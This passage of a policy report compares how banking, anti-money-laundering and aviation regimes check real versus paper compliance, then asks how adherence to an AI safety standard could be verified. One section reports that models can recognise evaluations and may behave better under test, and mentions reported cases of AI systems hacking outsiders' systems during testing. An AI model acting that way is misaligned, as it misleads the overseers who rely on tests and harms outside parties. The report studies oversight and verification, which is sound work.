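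The country is then rated Category 1 if it meets the standards for all eight elements, or Category 2 if it fails even one. Excellent laws therefore can't compensate for missing inspections, as they can in ICAO's overall score. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing services to the United States but can't add new ones. The same limits apply to codeshares, in which an American airline sells seats on a foreign airline's flights under its own flight number.

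This market access condition affects even well-run airlines from countries with weak authorities. That seems unfair, but it gives those airlines a reason to press their government to hire more inspectors. The FAA assessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and then moved it to Category 2. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican carriers could keep their US routes but not open new ones. Costa Rica was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2 at that time.

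The penalty works because airlines want to reach the American market, so it puts little pressure on a country whose airlines do not. It also depends on one powerful government judging other countries, whereas ICAO audits the United States as well.

### The methods compared

The FAA has its own column because it uses ICAO's standards but makes its own decisions and imposes its own restrictions.

| | Basel Committee | FATF | ICAO | FAA |
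|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | Experts from other members, then a second team | Experts from other countries | ICAO audit teams | American officials |
| **What they examine** | Binding banking rules and the impact of deviations | Laws, and the results they produce | Aviation laws, staff, licensing, inspections and enforcement | The same eight elements as ICAO, for airlines serving the US market |
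| **Do they test enforcement?** | No | Yes, with a separate rating | Yes, as part of the overall score and separately | Yes |
| **How they grade** | Four grades, limited by the worst component | Separate ratings for 40 Recommendations and 11 results | Percentage of applicable questions satisfied | Pass or fail, with every element required |
| **What follows a bad grade** | Publicity and later follow-up | Closer monitoring, possible listing, and countermeasures in extreme cases | Corrective action and publicity | No new US services or codeshares |

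## How often is adoption only on paper?

The best records come from anti-money-laundering rules. The FATF rates countries' laws and results separately, and its ratings show that most countries have adopted most of the required laws but few apply them well. Researchers who tested one of the rules by posing as customers also found it poorly applied, more so in the rich countries that had promoted it than in tax havens.

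### What the ratings show

The FATF (2022) compared laws with results across 120 jurisdictions. It found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but only 10% had effective supervision of banks and other regulated firms. The gap was also wide for beneficial ownership rules, which require companies to reveal who really owns or controls them so that criminals can't hide behind shell companies. About 52% of jurisdictions had adequate ownership laws, but only 9% were substantially effective. This means at least about five in six countries with adequate laws fell short in practice.

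The *Basel AML Index 2024*, from the Basel Institute on Governance (a non-profit separate from the Basel Committee), extends the comparison to 178 jurisdictions. On average, they earned 66% of the possible points for their laws and 28% for effectiveness. Effectiveness was highest in cooperating with other countries (44%) and lowest in investigating, prosecuting and punishing money laundering (20%). Laws may have improved since then. According to NGM's *About the FATF*, the FATF's 2024–25 annual report puts technical compliance above 75% in all major areas of its work.

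A score of 28% means that the average country applies its laws badly, not that it ignores 72% of them. The FATF rates effectiveness as low, moderate, substantial or high. If these ratings count as 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, a country rated moderate on everything scores 33%. A moderate rating means that a country achieves a goal only to some extent and needs major improvements, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), a law-firm article on Canada's latest evaluation. Canada received six substantial ratings and five moderate ones, which comes to 52%, and the article calls that a pass.

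Timing also widens the gap. The FATF can raise a country's technical ratings when the country passes new laws, but it doesn't update effectiveness ratings until the next full evaluation. In the 113 jurisdictions with follow-up reports, technical compliance rose by an average of 12 percentage points. If the 66% includes those gains, the average at the time of the original evaluations was about 58%, and the gap was about 30 points instead of 38.

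The average effectiveness score has fallen from 30% in 2021 because assessors evaluated 63 more countries, and the two averages imply that these scored about 24%. The assessors did not reassess the earlier countries, so the drop does not support the Basel Institute on Governance's conclusion that effectiveness is falling.

None of these figures measures how much money criminals launder. Assessors can count the cases that police bring, but not the ones they miss. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) likewise warns that its risk scores are not meant to measure actual laundering. Critics of the FATF's ratings point out that many countries with good marks for both laws and results are popular places to hide dirty money.

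### Posing as customers

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured conduct directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Under international standards, firms that set up companies for customers were supposed to identify the real owner, normally from certified identity documents. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company and preferred to stay anonymous. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries.

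The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so they could tell how each change affected the replies. The basic version came from a customer in a country with little corruption. Other versions hinted at a corrupt official or a terrorist financier, mentioned the international standard, or offered extra money for secrecy.

In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, including 22% in which it asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries that are not havens.

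The United States and Britain helped found the FATF and pressed tax havens to adopt its rules, yet firms in both countries were laxer than firms in the havens. One likely reason is that the FATF had blacklisted several havens in 2000, including the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, while nobody had put similar pressure on the United States. American law generally did not require these firms to identify the owners, so many ignored the international standard without breaking any law, and the American result is therefore not quite a case of adoption on paper.

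Emails telling firms about the standard made them no more likely to follow it, even when the emails mentioned penalties. Firms were less likely to ask for certified documents when a customer offered extra money. Not knowing the rule was therefore probably not the main problem.

The researchers stopped before buying any companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Firms that did not reply may have been suspicious, or may never have seen the email. But a criminal would also get no reply from them, so the number of firms someone has to approach is still a fair measure of how hard it is to get an anonymous company.

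The United States later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, then exempted most of the companies it covered. The requirement, part of the Corporate Transparency Act, took effect in January 2024. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025, when the Treasury exempted them. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also planned to delete the information it already held about US persons, partly for privacy and information security.

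The FATF published its evaluation of the United States in December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports the assessors' estimate that the remaining rule covers 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original was meant to cover 32 million companies. The assessors gave ownership transparency a low rating, as in 2016, but rated the country high or substantial on nine of 11 outcomes. The Treasury announced the result as recognition of an effective system. That description is fair for most of the system, but it doesn't reflect the low rating for ownership transparency, which matters most to someone looking for an anonymous company.

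### Mock compliance after the Asian financial crisis

Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) helps explain why governments adopt rules they do not apply. He studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the financial crisis of 1997, when the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and foreign investors pressed them to adopt international financial standards. The governments often responded with what Walter calls mock compliance, adopting a standard formally while companies and officials carried on much as before.

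Governments choose mock compliance when an open refusal would lose them loans or investment. Walter expects it when compliance is also expensive for private companies, which then press officials not to enforce the rule, and when outsiders cannot easily see non-compliance. If they could, the government would lose the investors it was trying to please.

Rules on corporate governance met both conditions. Suppose a new law requires companies to have independent directors. A family that controls a company can appoint a friend who meets the legal definition, and a foreign investor who reads the annual report will see an independent director listed. The investor would have to sit in on board meetings to find out whether the friend ever opposes the family.

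The standard for publishing economic statistics met neither condition. It cost private companies little, and anyone could check whether the figures had appeared on time. Compliance was mostly real. Banking supervision fell in between, because regulators adopted stricter rules on bad loans but could quietly be lenient with banks whose borrowers were in trouble.

These differences appeared within the same countries, so a country's general weakness cannot fully explain them. But Walter's evidence doesn't fully separate unwillingness from inability, because rules that are expensive and hard to observe also tend to need the most skilled officials. An AI safety standard with expensive tests and confidential results would meet both of Walter's conditions, since it would be expensive to follow and hard to observe.

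### The dispute over high compliance rates

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued more charitably in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep their agreements, since they negotiate them carefully and sign only those that suit them. When states fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous or because they lack the money, staff or expertise to carry it out. Some also need more time. On this view, penalties are mostly a waste of effort, and members should clarify the rules, share information, settle disputes and pay for training.

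George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states do usually comply and penalties are rare, but they thought this was because most agreements require little of states. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the penalties have to be.

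For example, suppose several countries limit each fishing fleet to 100,000 tonnes a year when no fleet catches more than 90,000. Every country complies without penalties, but the agreement saves no fish. If they lower the limit to 60,000 tonnes, each fleet can gain 30,000 by cheating. If inspectors catch half of the cheats, the penalty has to be worth more than 60,000 tonnes of fish to make cheating unprofitable on average.

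The rise in technical compliance since 2012 is some evidence against the claim that agreements require little, because many governments had to pass new laws. But a law is easy to pass if nobody enforces it, and the same governments' low effectiveness ratings suggest that they found it much harder to put the standard into practice.

Lack of capacity is clearly part of the reason adoption stays on paper in poor countries. The FATF president said, according to the Tribune, that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had a low effectiveness rating. A government that fails at almost everything is more likely to lack money and staff than to oppose each rule. Training such a country's investigators would probably achieve more than threatening it.

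The United States, by contrast, had the capacity to collect ownership reports, since it had already collected 15 million of them. The FATF's only other low rating was for supervision outside the financial sector, where lawyers, accountants and estate agents still aren't subject to comprehensive duties. When a capable government fails only on particular duties, it has probably decided that they aren't worth the cost or the opposition at home, and a penalty might change that decision but training won't.

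### Does review change behaviour?

Julia Morse studied whether the FATF's public lists have this effect in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She argued that the lists work mainly through banks and investors, who treat listed countries as riskier and charge them more or stay away. She tested this with survival analysis, which estimates how likely a country is to act in a given period if it has not already done so. She found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime, in line with the FATF standard, sooner than comparable unlisted ones, and that the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance.

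An IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), supports the first step in her argument. It estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country joins the grey list. The effect is hard to isolate because a country with weak financial controls may lose investors for other reasons. The effect also varies widely. For example, the credit rating agency S&P upgraded Croatia in September 2023, the same year the FATF grey-listed it.

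Morse's result concerns whether countries passed a law, so it is stronger evidence that lists produce formal adherence than that they change practice. The Basel Institute on Governance found a similar pattern in technical compliance. Of the 21 countries it lists as having improved most, 15 are or have been on the grey list. Countries with poor laws are more likely to be grey-listed and also have more room to improve, so some of them might have improved without being listed.

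There is less evidence on practice. NGM reports that 11 grey-listed countries notably improved their investigations and prosecutions, and 15 improved supervision and the private sector's implementation, by the FATF's own count for 2024–25. But the FATF doesn't issue new effectiveness ratings when it removes a country from the list, so the Basel Institute assumes that the country has reached at least a moderate level on every outcome. The institute's risk scores therefore can't show whether the improvement was real.

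Governments can also aim only to pass the evaluation. The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without attending to results. Its own rules partly encourage this. A country can become a candidate for the grey list if it receives poor technical ratings on 15 or more Recommendations, and a parliament can fix many of the legal gaps behind such ratings before an evaluation. Poor effectiveness ratings can also lead to listing, but they take much longer to improve.

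Australia is a possible example. In November 2024, ahead of an evaluation due in 2026, it extended its money laundering law to estate agents, lawyers and accountants. But transitional rules let firms use the old procedures for some identity checks on new customers until 31 March 2029. Legal 500's *Out Of The Grey* (2026) predicts that the reforms will keep Australia off the grey list, even though assessors will see little change in how firms make these checks. Thousands of newly regulated firms need time to prepare, so the delay doesn't prove that Australia passed the law to satisfy assessors. A better test will be whether firms change their procedures in 2029 or the government extends the deadline.

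### Signs of substantive adherence

A government that intends to enforce a rule has to pay for enforcement, so the budget is a good place to start. An outsider can check whether the supervisor's budget grew when the law gave it new duties, and whether the supervisor spent the money. The number of staff is meaningful only relative to their workload. If 20 inspectors each complete ten inspections a year, and the law covers 2,000 firms, each firm can expect a visit once a decade. Staff also need the right skills and enough pay to keep them from leaving for the firms they supervise.

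The number of inspections shows that staff are working, but officials can raise it by making short, friendly visits. It therefore also matters how long inspections last, whether inspectors choose the records they examine, whether they arrive unannounced, and how often they find violations. If inspectors never find violations while journalists and courts keep uncovering them, the inspections are probably a formality.

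The sanctions an authority imposes matter more than the maximum penalty in the law. Suppose a firm gains €20,000 by breaking a rule, the fine is €50,000, and the authority catches one violation in ten. The expected fine is €5,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. It also matters whether the authority collects its fines and ever penalises large or well-connected firms. A lack of sanctions, like a lack of convictions, proves little by itself.

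The best evidence comes from measuring the conduct that the rule is supposed to change. *Global Shell Games* is a good model because the researchers contacted firms directly and without warning, and did not rely on the government's records. A firm that knows it is being tested can comply only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions limits. But undercover tests work only when an outsider can pose as a customer. To check conduct inside a company, an authority has to rely on unannounced inspections, the company's original records and employees who are willing to talk.

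## How could adherence to an AI safety standard be checked?

No international body yet checks whether governments enforce safety rules for frontier AI. Most existing checks cover companies, and several rely on the companies' own reports. Researchers have proposed stronger systems, but inspectors would face problems that are unusual in banking or aviation, such as models that can detect when they are being tested.

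### The checks that exist

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima process. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting system for it. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, protects its models and informs the public, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

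The Hiroshima reports consist of companies' own answers about what they do. The OECD doesn't audit the answers, so a reader can compare two developers' descriptions of their tests but can't tell whether either is accurate. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

The Council of Europe's Convention requires each member to report on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private companies, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, where members will meet once the treaty is in force. The Conference can make recommendations and hold public hearings, but the treaty gives it no inspectors or grading system. Because governments write the reports themselves, the Conference may learn much more about new laws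 than about their enforcement.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks companies' compliance with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Other governments can judge how serious the EU is about enforcement by how many models the Office has tested and what it did about the failures.

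The international network of government AI institutes tests how models behave rather than reviewing documents. In joint exercises, institutes from several countries have run the same tests on the same models and compared the results. This is useful groundwork because a shared standard needs tests that produce the same results in every country that adopts it. However, the network doesn't assess whether its members adhere to a standard.

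### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

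According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models, and announce how they will introduce controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) as naming cybersecurity and biosecurity among the areas these controls should cover.

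Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

The Accord applies to companies, and its audits could reveal something about their conduct if the auditors see how models behave inside the firm. But the companies hire the auditors, who are supposed to start a month before the minimum standards are due. If each company writes its own internal standards, six companies could each pass an audit against a different standard.

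The audit results may also stay private. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators of safety problems. They also think it leaves most of the safety testing to the developers. A foreign government could therefore confirm in January that the auditors exist, but might learn nothing about what they found.

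Competitors could check each other. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A rival has the skill and motive to find faults, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them, so an independent body would need to be able to repeat the tests.

### Evidence of compliance on paper

New York City has already tried private audits of AI. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that they use the software.

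*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if the software largely replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether it does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. A government could fix much of this by requiring companies that consider themselves exempt to say so and explain why.

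The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge relied on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

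A complaint system was likely to fail here because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved in the decision. Victims of a cyberattack likewise usually can't tell which AI model the attackers used. An authority that enforces AI safety rules therefore has to look for violations itself.

Scores for companies' voluntary commitments are also low. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang et al., 2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

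The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave no company better than a C+ in its *AI Safety Index* in 2025. The index drew partly on companies' answers to a survey.

A score of zero on security may mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it protects them well and sensibly discloses nothing. A score can also be too high, since a company can publish an excellent safety plan and ignore it. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warned of this in *AI Certification* when they reviewed early certification schemes. They argued that a certificate's designers must ensure both that companies do what the certificate stands for and that the scheme achieves its goal.

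### Why AI is hard to inspect

Tests of AI go out of date quickly. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge that Abiri used to compare American and Chinese models, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and its GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Once most models score near the maximum on a test, it is no longer useful for comparing them. Tests named in a treaty might need replacing before all its members had ratified it.

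Cihon and colleagues suggested emphasising criteria that last, such as training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as the technology changes. For a safety standard, the treaty could require pre-release tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and let a technical committee choose the tests every year. A certificate also needs an expiry date, because a developer can give a model new tools after the test.

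Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and co-authors showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them to judge which were which. Given one of each at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

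A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it otherwise would. The result then makes the model look safer than it is, and the developer may not know. Chinese authorities take this possibility seriously. *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an Indian Express interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, notes that a Chinese safety framework lists models deceiving evaluators among its risks. However, the framework is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access.

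An inspector could compare test results with records of real use, looking for dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the tests. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. The records would have to protect users' privacy, and someone would have to read them or build software to do it.

The most dangerous use of a model may take place before any customer sees it. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) refers to disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outsiders' systems during testing. Rules that begin at release come too late for such cases. According to Zhao, China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public, although regulators can then look back at how the company trained the model. These rules would not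 cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

An AI company's internal use of its models is harder for outsiders to inspect than an aeroplane. Dario Amodei's plan for permanent outside evaluators would let someone observe that use, and effective protection for whistleblowers would also help.

Checking adherence to a standard takes expert staff. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do. Lee and Hedlin report that the American centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers. This suggests that the United States spends very little on checking its own industry, though it doesn't mean that Britain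 has spare capacity, because the British institute also tests foreign models.

China has more legal power over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share the work. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article, adds that some of these agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs.

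### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for a shared system, and it borrows from the aviation and money laundering reviews. Under the proposal, governments would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. A national regulator would license and inspect developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator met international minimum standards.

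Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. For example, Denmark would have to stop a hospital from importing scheduling software from a certified country if the software ran on a model from an uncertified one. Members could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan, explains that a jurisdiction could fail to adhere to the standard either because its regulations are too lax or because it doesn't enforce them.

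Import bans are expensive for the countries that impose them, so each member would prefer to leave them to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from uncertified countries would risk losing its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Governments that wanted to stop enforcing the rules would have to organise to do so, whereas normally those that want enforcement have to organise.

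The plan offers something to most participants. Countries with leading developers would keep their foreign customers, and their own regulators would handle the companies' secrets. Countries with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Developers would face similar rules everywhere and would be less exposed to a public backlash after an accident at a careless foreign firm. Trager and colleagues compare this with the ozone treaty of 1987, which American industry is believed to have supported partly because it wanted a level playing field. (Two of the plan's co-authors worked at Microsoft.)

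The plan's biggest weakness is that, like the American restrictions on foreign airlines, it depends on a market too valuable for outsiders to lose. If the United States and China both stayed out of the AI organisation, its members would have to ban products containing most of the world's leading models. The members' own hospitals and businesses would probably suffer more than the developers.

Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group and expanding it. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration would be a natural start. They have some leverage over chips, because the Netherlands and Japan make machines that advanced chip factories need. But the most advanced Dutch machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate. The plan would have a much better chance with the whole EU in the first group, but it would still be risky without the United States.

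The use of AI in making traded goods is hard to detect. An aircraft carries its country's registration on the outside, but a customs officer who opens a box of medical pumps can't see which AI model was used to design them or write their software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that global supply chains can make AI products nearly impossible to scrutinize unless regulators can rely on each other's standards. Regulators in member jurisdictions could do this for each other's goods, but not for goods from non-members.

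Members could require importers to declare which models their products use, and fine those who lie. They could also limit the ban to products that contain a model or connect to one, which experts can sometimes detect by examining the software. The ban would then not cover, for example, a pump that was designed with AI but doesn't contain or connect to a model. That gap seems acceptable, because the pump would still have to pass the ordinary safety rules for pumps.

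The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A government could also shield a civilian project from review by calling it military, because the same developer or data centre may do both kinds of work.

Foreign inspectors might also use their visits to learn how a rival builds its models, so Trager and colleagues leave inspections to national regulators. But the international reviewers would then depend on records from the regulator they were assessing, and a regulator that wanted to protect its industry could choose which ones to show.

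Reviewers would also find it hard to compare national rules line by line, as the Basel Committee does for banks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions covered the same four functions in similar terms, but through very different kinds of rules. Of the 17 that defined which AI they covered, only the EU and South Korea used a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The others used a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The same model could therefore be covered in one country and exempt in another, even if both had adopted the standard in good faith. It would be fairer to check whether each country achieves the same result, such as its regulator hearing about serious incidents in time.

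### Verification between the United States and China

The United States and China are unlikely to take each other's regulators at their word. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore how the two countries could check shared commitments, including how to turn general goals into concrete claims that can be checked. Inspectors could try to disprove a claim such as "This data centre did not train a model above a certain size in November", whereas "We develop AI safely" is too vague to test.

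The paper discusses three approaches that can work together:

- **Oversight-based verification** relies on people and institutions, such as inspectors who read a company's logs.
- **Proof-based verification** relies on technical evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that a developer ran an agreed test.
- **Infrastructure-based verification** relies on the chips and data centres that AI needs.

Arms control provides a precedent for checking a narrow claim without seeing everything. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could check vehicles leaving the factory that were large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to tour the production lines. Inspectors could not monitor AI models this way, because a trained model fits on a portable drive. Chips and power supplies are much harder to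 hide, which is a good reason to start with data centres.

Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. China could, for example, prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing over the model. Some recent chips already allow this on a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. Governments and companies would have to invest heavily in secure data centres before using these techniques for highly sensitive computations.

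*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Even then, a proof covers only the computers a country has declared. It can show that the right test ran on a particular model, but not that no second model exists in an undeclared building. To find one, a government would need satellite images, records of electricity use or chip sales, or an informant.

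Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work. They note that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept still requires research, tests and talks with authorities and companies. A government that signed a treaty with a rival now would therefore have to rely mostly on intelligence, public records and whatever inspections the rival allowed.

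### Grading a country on incident reporting

Incident reporting is a good place to begin because incidents leave traces outside the company. A standard might require frontier developers to report serious incidents, including those in internal testing, to a national authority within 72 hours. Reviewers visiting an imaginary country, Novaria, would start with its law.

| What the standard requires | What Novaria's law provides | Met? |
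|---|---|---|
| Covers all frontier developers | Covers all of them | Yes |
| Includes internal testing and use | Includes both | Yes |
| Report within 72 hours | Report within seven days | No |
| Authority can demand logs | It can | Yes |
| Penalties for failing to report | Fines of up to 2% of revenue | Yes |

The longer deadline matters because other countries may need a warning while an attack is under way. But most Novarian companies that report do so within three days anyway, so the reviewers decide that the impact is limited and rate the law "largely compliant" on the Basel Committee's scale.

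Next, the reviewers look at practice. The authority received 12 reports last year, but the reviewers can learn little from that number until they know how many incidents took place. They compile their own list from court cases, news stories, victims, foreign authorities and company employees, without looking at the authority's files. The list contains 10 reportable incidents, and only four of them are among the 12 reports.

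If those 10 are typical, companies reported 40% of incidents. The 12 reports would then represent about 30 incidents:

estimated incidents = reports × incidents on the independent list ÷ incidents on both = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, since five matches would give 24 incidents and three would give 40. The estimated reporting rate is also probably too high, because a company has more reason to report an incident that is about to become public, and reviewers are most likely to find those incidents.

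The reviewers then find that the authority demanded logs after two of the 12 reports and accepted the company's account of the other ten. It fined nobody, even though it had read about three of the six unreported incidents in the newspapers. The reviewers rate Novaria "low" on the FATF's scale for results. Novaria's government could truthfully tell its partners that it had adopted nearly all of the standard, but its developers would still face little pressure to follow it.

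A year later, Novaria has hired more investigators and fined two companies. The authority receives 20 reports, which include eight of the 10 incidents on a new independent list. This suggests that 80% of incidents were reported, which puts the estimated total at 25. Reports have risen by two thirds although there were probably fewer incidents, so a rival would be wrong to cite the increase as proof that Novaria is careless.

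Reviewers could also run drills in which they stage a harmless breach at a company, with the chief executive's agreement but without telling staff, and see whether a report reaches the authority in time. Like the emails in *Global Shell Games*, a drill would measure conduct directly.

The United States would do badly on the first step at the federal level. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, though some states have passed reporting laws. This gap matters more because of the planned hotline with China, since neither government can pass on a warning its companies never gave it.

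## What do laws and agreements allow when other countries do not keep up?

A government that has joined a treaty can usually leave by giving notice, often without having to justify the decision. If it stays, it is much harder to legally justify breaking the rules on the grounds that rivals follow looser ones. International law excuses non-compliance only in narrow circumstances, and lost business alone almost never qualifies. Governments that expect this problem write exceptions into their rules. The EU did so with a banking standard, and used the exception when the United States fell behind in adopting it.

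### Leaving a treaty, or suspending it

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 bars parties from leaving unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, a party must give at least 12 months' notice.

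Arms control treaties often require a country to give a reason as well as notice before it leaves. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. His complaint about China was a strategic version of the competitiveness argument. The United States did not have to prove it to a court, because the treaty let the country that wanted to leave judge whether its reasons were sufficient.

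Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies when a member commits a material breach, either by repudiating the treaty or by violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many members, one member's breach doesn't automatically release the others, but they can end or suspend the treaty if they all agree. A member specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other member can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position.

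The last of these options was designed for agreements such as disarmament treaties, where one country's cheating can make everyone else's restraint dangerous. A limit on training frontier models might qualify, since a single secret training run could cancel much of the benefit. A duty to publish test results probably wouldn't, because the other members' results would still be useful if one country stopped publishing.

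Article 60 is no help against a rival that never joined, because an outsider has no obligation to breach.

A party can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A government that joined an AI standard knowing that its main rival was outside would fail the first condition. It would have a better case if it had joined only because the rival did, and the rival then left. But if the treaty had an exit clause, the other members could argue that the parties had foreseen departures.

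### Breaking a treaty out of necessity

Necessity excuses a breach without ending the treaty. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, sets the conditions. Courts treat much of the articles' content as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the countries to which the government owes the obligation, or of the international community. A government can't plead necessity if it helped to cause the situation or if the obligation itself rules out the plea. It must comply again once the danger has passed, and it may have to compensate others for their losses.

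A government that feared military defeat by a rival with better AI could plausibly claim an essential interest. It would struggle to show that dropping a safety standard was the only way to protect that interest, since it could instead restrict chip exports or spend more on research. The condition about other countries' interests is perhaps the hardest to meet, because a shared AI safety standard exists largely to protect people abroad. The government's fear of falling behind may be stronger when the models are more dangerous, but the breach would then also put its partners at greater risk.

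### The Danube dams

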